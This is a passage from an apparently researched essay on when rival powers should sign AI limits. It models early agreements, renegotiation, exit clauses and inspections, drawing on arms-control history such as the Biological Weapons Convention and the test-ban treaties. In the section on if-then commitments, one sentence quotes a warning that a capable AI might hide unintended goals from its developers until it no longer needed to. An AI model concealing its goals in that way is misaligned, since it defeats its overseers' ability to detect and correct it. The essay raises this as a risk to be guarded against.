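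The rates are illustrative, but they show how much the two-date model's base case assumes about the tools. It assumes a 60 percent chance that they arrive while the parties wait. At a rate of 0.3 a year, reaching that chance takes about three years, during which the window has a 37 percent chance of closing. With the model's other numbers unchanged, that is already above the break-even probability of 26 percent. A one-year adoption lag raises the chance of closing to 46 percent, or to 53 percent if both rates also double.

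The real events are unlikely to be independent. A single burst of AI progress might produce an excellent auditor and a decisive lead within the same few months, and then even a short lag would be too long. But if AI also halved the time needed to test and install the tools, doubling both rates would leave the chance at 57 percent. AI could shorten some of the lag by helping engineers review designs. It will probably do less to speed up building factories and persuading suspicious officials. Governments that intend to wait could shorten the lag by testing designs with their rivals and fitting sensors to data centres before any treaty requires them.

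## Whether an early agreement can be revised

Suppose two powers sign a weak agreement now, and much better inspection tools arrive three years later. The tools strengthen the agreement only if both governments agree to use them. In the two-date model, r is the chance that they do, and the base case sets it at 50 percent. *Renegotiation* means changing the terms of an agreement already in force, or replacing it when it expires. Some treaties became far stricter within a few years of signing, while others have kept the same text for half a century.

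### Four ways to change a treaty

| Route | What it takes | What happens if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Consent of all parties, or of a set majority | The old terms continue |
| Review conference | A scheduled meeting, often run by consensus | The old terms continue |
| Expiry with renewal | A new decision before a fixed date | The agreement ends |
| Withdrawal | Notice from one party | The others continue without it, or a two-party agreement ends |

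Arms treaties often let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews how states have used such clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but changed its mind before the notice ran out. It left in 2003, although many other members don't recognise its departure. If a treaty has no exit clause, then under international law a state generally can't leave without the others' consent.

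### The fallback decides who has leverage

The last column of the table matters most when the parties disagree. Suppose an early agreement is worth 20 to one power and 10 to the other, and better tools would raise the total from 30 to 60. If the old terms continue when talks fail, each power will insist on at least what it has now, and dividing the extra 30 equally would give them 35 and 25. If the agreement has expired and neither power gets anything without a new one, an equal division gives them 30 each. So the first power prefers an agreement that continues, and the second prefers one that expires.

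The first power might also block an upgrade. Suppose the only workable form of the new inspections would expose some of its secrets, leaving it with 15 and its rival with 45. It would refuse while the old terms gave it 20, even though the change doubles the total, but would accept if the alternative gave it nothing. The rival could buy its consent with a side payment of more than 5, if the two could find something suitable to trade.

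But expiry doesn't always help the side with the worse terms. If the first power could get 25 by racing, it would demand at least that much after expiry. An equal division of the remaining 35 would give it 42.5 and its rival 17.5, which is less than the 25 the rival would have got under the old terms. Fearon reaches a similar result in a model where each side knows only its own losses from going without an agreement. The side that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get the terms it wants. In AI, that side may well be the one with the lead.

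### Why states put end dates on agreements

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos models states that don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them until they have lived under it. The greater their uncertainty, the more reason they have to limit the agreement's duration and plan to renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little from experience. This could easily happen with AI. If serious accidents halved after two powers signed an agreement, they might not know whether its limits had worked, developers had become more careful or the drop was due to chance.

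A later essay by Koremenos, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted room to expand. A limited term let both groups sign. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last.

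Revising terms to reflect a shift in power isn't always a defect. If the African producers had been stuck with their 1962 quotas, they would have had more and more reason to leave. But Brazil's share fell by about eight percentage points over two decades, and an AI power could lose far more in a year.

Koremenos tested the theory on 234 randomly chosen agreements, mostly from the second half of the twentieth century, and found strong support for it. Economic agreements are especially exposed to unexpected changes in supply and demand, and over 80 percent of them have an end date, compared with just over half of environmental agreements, according to Koremenos's book on the same data. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that states' existing legal ties, as well as uncertainty, shape how long they make new agreements last.

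A limited term can also get an agreement signed sooner. In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each holds out, hoping the other will give in. In one of his examples, the advantage of getting the better deal is worth a fifth as much per year as having any deal at all, and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they wait a year on average and have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year.

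That example assumes a permanent deal. If the deal instead lasted five years and the states then had to bargain again, the gain from holding out would shrink by about 60 percent, and the same calculation gives an average wait of less than five months. But the states would face that wait every five years, so over three decades they would spend about two years without an agreement instead of one, unless the old terms stayed in force during the talks.

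Some evidence suggests that a limited term helps states reach a first agreement sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that, in a random sample, agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. States may also tend to choose permanent terms for subjects that are harder to settle, in which case the end date explains only part of the difference. Still, two powers that fear losing their chance to agree have good reason to consider a limited term, because a shorter negotiation leaves less time for that chance to disappear.

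### What happens as the end date approaches

Forethought's 2026 essay warns that two powers might race for a better bargaining position just before a deal expired. Finke adds that AI developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand. The parties might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Everyone with a stake in the decision would also know when to lobby.

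By the time of renewal, the parties may know who is ahead, so they no longer bargain behind the veil of ignorance. Expecting this can cause problems when they negotiate the first agreement. Tingley's model of repeated bargaining between parties whose strength changes, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, predicts that a higher chance of meeting again makes the result less efficient, because it worsens the commitment problems caused by the change in strength. A power that expects to fall behind may therefore resist a short agreement, while one that expects to pull ahead may insist on it.

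A deadline also has to be credible. Fearon describes how governments in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made the necessary concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let a similar deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Two AI powers that expect to extend their agreement at the last minute may also each wait for the other to concede.

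Some agreements can also be extended only for a limited time. New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed extensions of no more than five years. The two countries extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

The two-date model can show how these effects might offset each other. Suppose a shorter term raises r from 0.5 to 0.6, because it forces both powers back to the table. An early agreement that survives is then worth 55.2 on average instead of 51, and the value of signing rises from 36.8 to:

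0.8 × 55.2 − 4 = 40.2

The break-even probability falls from about 26 to 20 percent, so signing early becomes attractive even when the window is fairly safe. But suppose that racing before expiry also raises f, the chance of collapse, from 0.2 to 0.25. Signing is then worth:

0.75 × 55.2 − 5 = 36.4

No gain remains. Near these values, a shorter term produces a net gain only if it raises the chance of an upgrade by more than two percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of collapse.

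### Two treaties that became stricter

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 had committed its members mainly to research, and the protocol added binding cuts in 1987. It initially required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to stop using them almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 the industrialised countries moved their own deadline up to 1996. A 2016 amendment extended the protocol to cover HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

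The rules made this easier. If members fail to reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical the protocol already covers, they can do so by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority includes enough of both the developing and the industrialised countries. The change then binds every member without a new round of ratification. Only new chemicals need a formal amendment. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years, so proposals for stricter limits come up regularly. Members also had good reasons to agree, because substitutes developed by manufacturers made each further cut cheaper and a fund created in 1990 helped developing countries pay for the switch.

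The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 became stricter without an expiry date or a majority vote. It set aside the members' territorial claims, banned military activity and allowed inspections, but it didn't cover mining. Members could call a review conference after 30 years. Forethought's essay suggests that this provision arguably made the treaty feasible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

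Nobody ever called the conference. In 1988 the members negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under regulation, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the members instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining indefinitely and took effect in 1998. The ability to block change therefore led to a stronger agreement. It probably helped that nobody was mining in Antarctica, so no government had to close a profitable industry.

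### A treaty that became permanent and one that froze

When governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, they disagreed about how long it should last. *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes the Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo, who warned against binding future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that didn't withdraw. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 with an initial term of 25 years, counted from its entry into force in 1970. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Koremenos treats this as an example of the uncertainty her model describes and the solution it predicts.

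In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained a stronger review process, a commitment to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. But they could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive final document.

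States strengthened nuclear inspections without amending the NPT. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and wider access. Each state decides separately whether to accept the protocol. This may be the closest precedent for adding better verification to an early AI agreement, but because acceptance is voluntary, the states that most need inspecting can decline.

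The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no end date and no scheduled review. Any member can propose an amendment, but it binds only the states that accept it. Between 1968 and 1975, governments added separate agreements on rescuing astronauts, liability for damage and registering spacecraft. They had much less success with resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called for an international regime to govern the Moon's resources, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined.

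The states best placed to exploit space kept the Outer Space Treaty, which leaves open who owns the resources a company extracts. This suited them, and nobody could force them to change it. Leaving the text unchanged also has advantages, since it still bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

### How often do treaties get stronger?

In these four cases, members strengthened an agreement most easily when the states able to block a change had little to lose from it. A procedure that didn't require everyone's approval and technical changes that made stricter terms cheaper to meet also helped. An end date was neither necessary nor sufficient for strengthening an agreement. The Montreal Protocol and the Antarctic Treaty became stricter without one, while the NPT's members used its end date to make the existing treaty permanent.

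An AI agreement between two powers would lack some of these advantages. Neither would let the other outvote it, so a voting rule like the Montreal Protocol's would help little unless other states also had votes and both powers accepted the result. The two powers could instead agree in advance to let a technical body adjust certain limits. But the most valuable improvement would probably be more intrusive inspection, and the power with more to hide would have a stronger reason to object.

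Fearon gives some reasons for optimism. An existing agreement provides precedents and rules for the next round of talks, and it makes failure more politically damaging because the whole arrangement may seem in danger. Powers that signed early might therefore find an upgrade easier to negotiate than a first agreement, at least if their relations have not worsened since.

We can't estimate how often upgrades succeed from four famous treaties, so a larger set is useful. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, Thompson, Broude and Haftel count more than 3,000 agreements that protect foreign investors. States have renegotiated or terminated about 300, roughly one in ten. The usual explanation is that governments did this to regain freedom of action rather than to bind themselves more tightly. If that is mostly right, the share of agreements that became stronger is well below one in ten.

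This doesn't mean that r is below 0.1, because most investment agreements had no new tools to adopt. *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?* examines the effect of arbitration cases, from which a government can learn what it has really agreed to. An AI agreement might produce such lessons much faster. But if r were as low as 0.1, signing early would be worth only 23.4 in the model, and signing would be the better choice only if the window had at least a 53 percent chance of closing.

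### Exit terms for an AI agreement

Finke asks when the parties to an AI agreement should loosen its limits. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train a model, while a few countries with less AI capability have not joined. None of the treaties he surveyed, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

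An AI limit needs something more, because its purpose is to hold development back until it becomes safe. Finke judges possible conditions mainly by how accurately they track the danger from AI, and then by how much freedom they leave each state, how easy they are to verify and whether they have a good precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but AI may be no safer when that date arrives. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI would be a more accurate guide, but nobody yet knows how to decide how much progress is enough, and developers would have a strong incentive to meet any test without making their AI safer.

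He therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and deciding how to relax them later. The agreement would run for five years and create a new organisation at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

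A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short notice, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

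The plan gives the parties time to learn, in line with Koremenos's theory, but its fallback is risky. If an extension needs both powers' consent, either can end the agreement by refusing. A leader that expected to win a race could then demand better terms for staying. Letting the old limits continue automatically would weaken that threat, but it would also let a power that liked the limits keep them after they had served their purpose.

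The short notice period involves a similar trade-off. It protects members from an outsider, but it also gives them only four months' warning if one of them leaves, and that member may have been preparing for much longer.

Five years may also be too long to wait for the first revision. In the baseline case of Gan's model, monitoring can support a pause only until month 18.9. If a computing cap weakened at the same rate, the parties would have to strengthen it more than three years before their first scheduled decision.

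## What an agreement signed too early can cost

In the two-date model's base case, an early agreement is worth 30 if it lasts, even if nobody upgrades it, and loses 20 if it collapses. People who call a treaty premature doubt those numbers, but they may have any of six harms in mind.

| Cost | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Undetected cheating | Lowers E for the side that complies |
| False accusations | Raise f |
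| False security | Lowers E, and raises K if the breach comes to light late |
| Bad terms that persist | Lower E, and r if one side likes the terms |
| Effort diverted from a better agreement | Mostly lowers r and p |
| Parties misjudge their own interests | Lowers E, and raises f if one side later wants to leave |

A government that complies while its rival cheats may lose ground every month, so E can be negative for it. If it trusts the inspections, it may also spend less on its own defences and be less ready when it discovers the cheating. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government tends to ignore even known violations. It argues that officials want to protect the negotiating process, so they keep complying long after their opponents have stopped.

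False accusations can also end a sound agreement. If a monitoring system has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing a party that is complying, the chance of at least one false accusation over five years is about 23 percent. If every false accusation led to a collapse, the risk from this cause alone would exceed the 20 percent assumed in the base case for all causes together.

An agreement signed too early can divert time and money from better solutions. Diplomats who spend years maintaining a weak treaty have less time to negotiate a strong one, and politicians may stop funding better coordination tools because they think the problem is solved.

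Changing one number at a time shows which complaints matter most. Halving E raises the break-even probability from 26 to 37 percent, and doubling K raises it to 32 percent. Doubling f raises it to 51 percent, because a collapse destroys both the early agreement and the chance to upgrade it. A critic who can show that a treaty would probably collapse therefore has a stronger case than one who can show that its terms are mediocre. But the break-even probability would be 79 percent if a lasting early agreement did harm, with E at −20, and parties who waited would refuse to sign one like it.

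### What a breach teaches

When an agreement collapses, the damage depends partly on what the parties conclude about each other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, analyses how states that mistrust each other can build trust. A trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cannot see directly whether another is trustworthy, so it has to judge by what the other does.

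Suppose a government is 70 percent confident that its rival is trustworthy. It thinks inspectors would have a 50 percent chance of finding a secret training programme if the rival is untrustworthy, and a 5 percent chance if it is trustworthy, perhaps because a ministry had acted without permission. If inspectors find one, the government's confidence should fall to 19 percent. Suppose instead that the agreement collapses over an ambiguous sensor reading, which had a 50 percent chance of happening if the rival is untrustworthy and a 30 percent chance if it is trustworthy. The government's confidence should then fall only to 58 percent.

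A collapse that both sides blame on weak tools may therefore leave them able to try again with better ones. If they can start afresh, the break-even probability falls to 8 percent. According to a War on the Rocks analysis of a range of arms control cases, people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and agreements are possible even when relations are tense. But a government that cheated will also blame the tools, and weak tools make an innocent explanation more plausible and harder to confirm.

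Kydd finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. By Kydd's reasoning, signing a treaty early does little to build trust if the treaty has no inspections, because a state that plans to cheat risks very little by signing. Admitting inspectors is a better signal of trustworthiness because it hurts a cheater more than an honest state.

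Good behaviour under an agreement can also be hard to interpret. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* shows that when a state strictly answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, even hostile states have a strong incentive to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. If an AI power complied for three years under threat of immediate retaliation, other states would have learned little about what it would do once retaliation could no longer stop it.

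### Inspectors can see too little or too much

Better inspections would reduce several of these problems, but they would also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that might secretly arm and another that wants to monitor it. In their model, an agreement is possible only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or win an arms race than keep the agreement.

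Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state that might arm will comply if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total the two sides save by having an agreement, and the monitoring state can offer all of it as a reward for compliance. B is what the cheater gains by becoming armed instead of facing punishment, and k is the cost of trying.

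For example, let S be 10, B be 40 and k be 1. If λ is 10 percent, inspectors need at least a 22 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If cheating gets faster and λ doubles to 20 percent, they need about 63 percent. Suppose that inspections with more than a 50 percent chance of detection would expose too many military secrets. An agreement is then possible when λ is 10 percent but not when it is 20 percent.

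Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is a strong argument for developing *privacy-preserving verification*, checks that confirm compliance without revealing other secrets. However, Coe and Vaynman assume that such checks could in principle detect every breach, which may not be true for hidden chips.

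Iraq shows how a trade-off between transparency and security can lead to a false accusation. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

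A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. A state further behind in AI than its rival believes might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty supports waiting for better tools. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. In the second round, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides signed in 1987. But Soviet leaders had also changed their view of inspections, having concluded that their generals'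 objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

Coe and Vaynman selected their few cases for variety, so their evidence doesn't show how often this trade-off prevents an agreement. Still, the trade-off would probably be severe for AI. The same data centre may run a company's unreleased models and a government's military work, and inspectors using today's methods could learn about both. If the agreement then collapsed, those secrets would remain exposed, so intrusive inspections can raise K as well as lower f.

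Two powers without privacy-preserving tools can still agree on limits that each can check from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked this way because battleships couldn't be built in secret. The closest AI equivalent is a limit on very large data centres, which satellites can spot. Limits on what the chips compute are much riskier to sign before privacy-preserving tools exist.

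Governments sometimes accept weak monitoring on purpose. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that when domestic politics becomes unsettled, rivals that had relied on informal understandings may hedge by signing lightly monitored agreements. Rivals that expect deception are more likely to take a calculated risk on an intensively verified agreement.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is probably the clearest case of governments signing a ban they couldn't check. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) covers much of this history. Earlier talks had always combined biological and chemical weapons, but Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Its draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. On 25 November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological programme. The Soviet Union opposed a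 separate treaty until 1971, when American and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text that dropped both British provisions. Governments signed the Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme, which would use genetic engineering to make germs into better weapons. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were reserve plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

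The papers behind that decision are still secret. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) points to the threats Soviet leaders saw abroad and to biologists who appealed to military needs because they wanted to bring genetic engineering to a country that lagged in their field.

Mistaken beliefs about the United States may have contributed too. After the 1969 announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the American programme was secretly continuing, and they stopped only in mid-1971. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who thought a false belief about American anthrax weapons might have led the Soviets to massively expand their own anthrax work. Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the American deception had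 not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both views could be right if the false belief affected only the scale of the anthrax work. The Convention provided no inspections that the United States could have used to show it was complying.

Western governments got a detailed account of the Soviet programme only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, and that September Russia promised to open its military laboratories. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed in 2014.

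### The failed attempt to add inspections

In 1994 the Convention's members set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol on compliance. Tucker explains in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* why this was so hard. A small quantity of a biological agent can matter militarily, and a modern plant can grow that much in days, then flush away all traces in a few hours. Vaccine makers need the same germs, so whether a laboratory is breaking the rules may depend on what its owners intend.

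After more than six years, the group's chairman produced a 210-page draft. It would have required members to declare relevant sites, accept routine visits and allow short-notice investigations when another member suspected a violation. The draft needed the consent of all 56 participating countries. American officials found 37 serious problems with it and concluded that it would endanger trade secrets and legitimate research on defences without stopping a determined cheat. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the United States also worried that the protocol would give the false impression that an international body could verify compliance.

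On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the idea of any binding protocol, the Acronym Institute reported. That December, on the last day of a conference to review the Convention, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the chairman suspended the conference to keep it from failing outright.

Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard to avoid concluding that the two decades since have been wasted. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that a working group still has compliance and verification on its agenda, with five negotiating days left before it reports to a conference in 2027. More than half a century after it was signed, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal inspection system.

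The Convention has also done little to settle accusations. Its members can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, but according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, only Russia has ever done so, in 2022, over a debunked claim about laboratories in Ukraine.

### Was the ban still worth signing?

Defenders of the Convention say that it made biological weapons illegitimate, and NTI credits it with setting an international standard and helping to deter countries from acquiring them. But by Tucker's figures, the number of countries that had biological weapons or were seeking them rose from five to about a dozen in roughly the first 25 years after the Convention took effect. Nobody can know whether the number would have risen further without a ban.

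The United States had given up its offensive programme more than two years before it signed the treaty, so trust in a Soviet promise wasn't why it disarmed. The Soviet leadership had already approved the expansion of its own programme. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would probably have looked much the same, but the United States and Britain would have had a weaker basis for demanding in 1990 that Moscow close it.

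A treaty with inspections was probably not available in 1972, given the Soviet position, but the governments could have kept biological and chemical weapons in the same talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, does have inspections, so a joint treaty might have extended inspections to biological weapons about two decades later. But compliance is harder to check for biological weapons, and that might have delayed both bans.

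Signing seems to have been better than waiting, mainly because the countries that complied gave up so little. In the model's terms, E was small but probably positive, and the treaty never collapsed. The stronger lesson is about r, since members who expected to add verification later have not managed it, partly because one powerful member came to think that inspections would do it more harm than good.

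An AI treaty with the same weakness could do far more damage. Leitenberg notes that Soviet delivery systems for biological weapons could reach no part of the continental United States except Alaska. But a power that secretly broke an AI limit might gain a decisive lead, and the side that complied would have given up work it still wanted to do.

### Agreeing before knowing what you want

A treaty can be a mistake even if everyone obeys it. Forethought proposes early deals about future resources, but raises the objection that people would bind themselves before they had thought enough about what they value. A person might sell her claim to future wealth because she can't imagine using it, then discover many good uses for it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about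 shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became enormously rich.

Governments have more advisers than those citizens had, but they may still misjudge what distant resources are worth. One government may also have much better AI advice than another. The officials who sign would also commit people who weren't consulted, including future generations.

Forethought proposes several safeguards, written mainly for deals between individuals. One is a test that lets people make a deal only if they show that they understand it. Forethought concedes that reasonable people would disagree about how much understanding to require, as they do for euthanasia and organ donation. The test would work even less well between great powers, because neither would let an outsider decide whether it was wise enough to sign. A legislature could ask for an independent assessment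 before ratifying an agreement, which would catch some errors but not those that everyone shares.

Another safeguard would cancel a deal if someone later showed that a party had seriously misjudged it, given what that party could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgment alone. Forethought suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide. This safeguard addresses the problem most directly, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because a power that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to claim that its earlier reasoning was flawed. The two sides would also have to trust the same model, and cancelling a deal can't restore a lead that one of them gave up while the deal was in force. Such a clause could easily raise f by more than it raises E.

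A cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10 percent of their future resources, limits the damage from any mistake without requiring anyone to judge wisdom. It may also preserve more of the benefit of an agreement than one would expect. In Forethought's example of two evenly matched powers, racing for 10,000 units is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100, while an even split gives each 5,000. If they agree only that the winner will give the loser 10 percent, each has an even chance of about 9,000 or 1,000 units, which is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 3,000.

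Under those assumptions about risk, a capped deal is thirty times as good as no deal. But it leaves the winner with nine times as much as the loser, which gives the winner the power to stop sharing. An even split would be easier to enforce because it would keep the two sides in balance, but it would commit far more of the future before either side had time to think about it.

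## Options between signing now and waiting

Two governments can guard against some of these mistakes without giving up on an early agreement. They have three options, each of which covers a different risk: binding themselves to part of the agreement now, settling in advance what would bind them later, or using the wait to make a later agreement more likely.

| Hedge | What the parties commit to now | Risk it mainly covers |
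|---|---|---|
| Narrow agreement | Only the limits that existing tools can check | Undetected cheating |
| If-then commitment | Limits that apply once a stated event happens | Binding too early, or reacting too late |
| Text held ready | Full terms that take effect once certifiers approve the checks | Slow negotiations after the tools arrive |
| Tools first | Money and staff for verification | Tools arriving late |
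| Slower development | A lower pace of AI progress | The window closing |

### Signing only what the parties can check

An obvious narrow agreement for AI would limit only very large data centres, which satellites can spot, but it may leave out much of the danger. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, would need little more than a day to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which their draft agreement bans training. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 days, and one of 16 chips about two years. Their draft therefore requires governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10, those of 100 by day 100 and the smallest in the second year.

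A fixed limit on computing also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the limit would have to drop to 1/27 of its original level after three years to hold capability constant.

Governments can limit an agreement to what they can already check, as they did with nuclear tests. In the early 1960s nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests and had no inspection clause. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments.

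The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China didn't join and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all of them underground.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. To check compliance, each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. In the 1980s American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought the officials were overestimating the explosions. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site. A protocol signed in 1990 gave inspectors the right to do this for large tests, and the treaty took effect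 that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and provides for a global network of 321 monitoring stations. It can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and some never have. Most of the network is running anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

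There is a good case that the partial ban delayed the full one. Much of the public pressure for a ban had come from fear of fallout, and it faded once the tests moved underground. To win the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support for the partial ban, the Kennedy administration also promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a full ban would have stopped.

But a full ban in 1963 required one side to give way on inspections, and neither seemed ready to. The partial treaty's preamble committed its members to seek an end to all tests, and in 1991 some of them used a conference on amending the treaty to push for a full ban, which the United States opposed. The partial ban probably made a full one less urgent, but it's unlikely to have prevented one in the 1960s. Weapons laboratories that wanted to keep testing contributed a good deal to later delays.

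### Triggers and texts held ready

An *if-then commitment* binds the parties only when an event they specified happens. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI companies, the trigger is a model failing a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer pauses certain research, and other developers then pause too while the failure is investigated. One obstacle is antitrust law, which may prohibit competitors from agreeing to pause.

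Sceptics can accept such a commitment more easily than an immediate limit, because they expect the trigger never to be met. But the trigger may come too late. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a developer has trained such a system, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive inspections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also warns in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a capable AI with goals its developers didn't intend might realise this and hide those goals until it no longer needed to.

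A trigger between rival states also works only if several steps all succeed. Suppose tests catch a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, its government reports the result 90 percent of the time, and the two governments agree 80 percent of the time that the report requires a pause. The commitment then works in only about 58 percent of cases.

Governments could instead agree on a complete text now and let it take effect once technicians certify that the inspections work. In the earlier example, better tools arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year and the window closes at a rate of 0.15 a year. If governments negotiate for two years after the tools arrive, the chance of getting an agreement in time is 49 percent. If they only had to wait six months for certification, it would be 62 percent.

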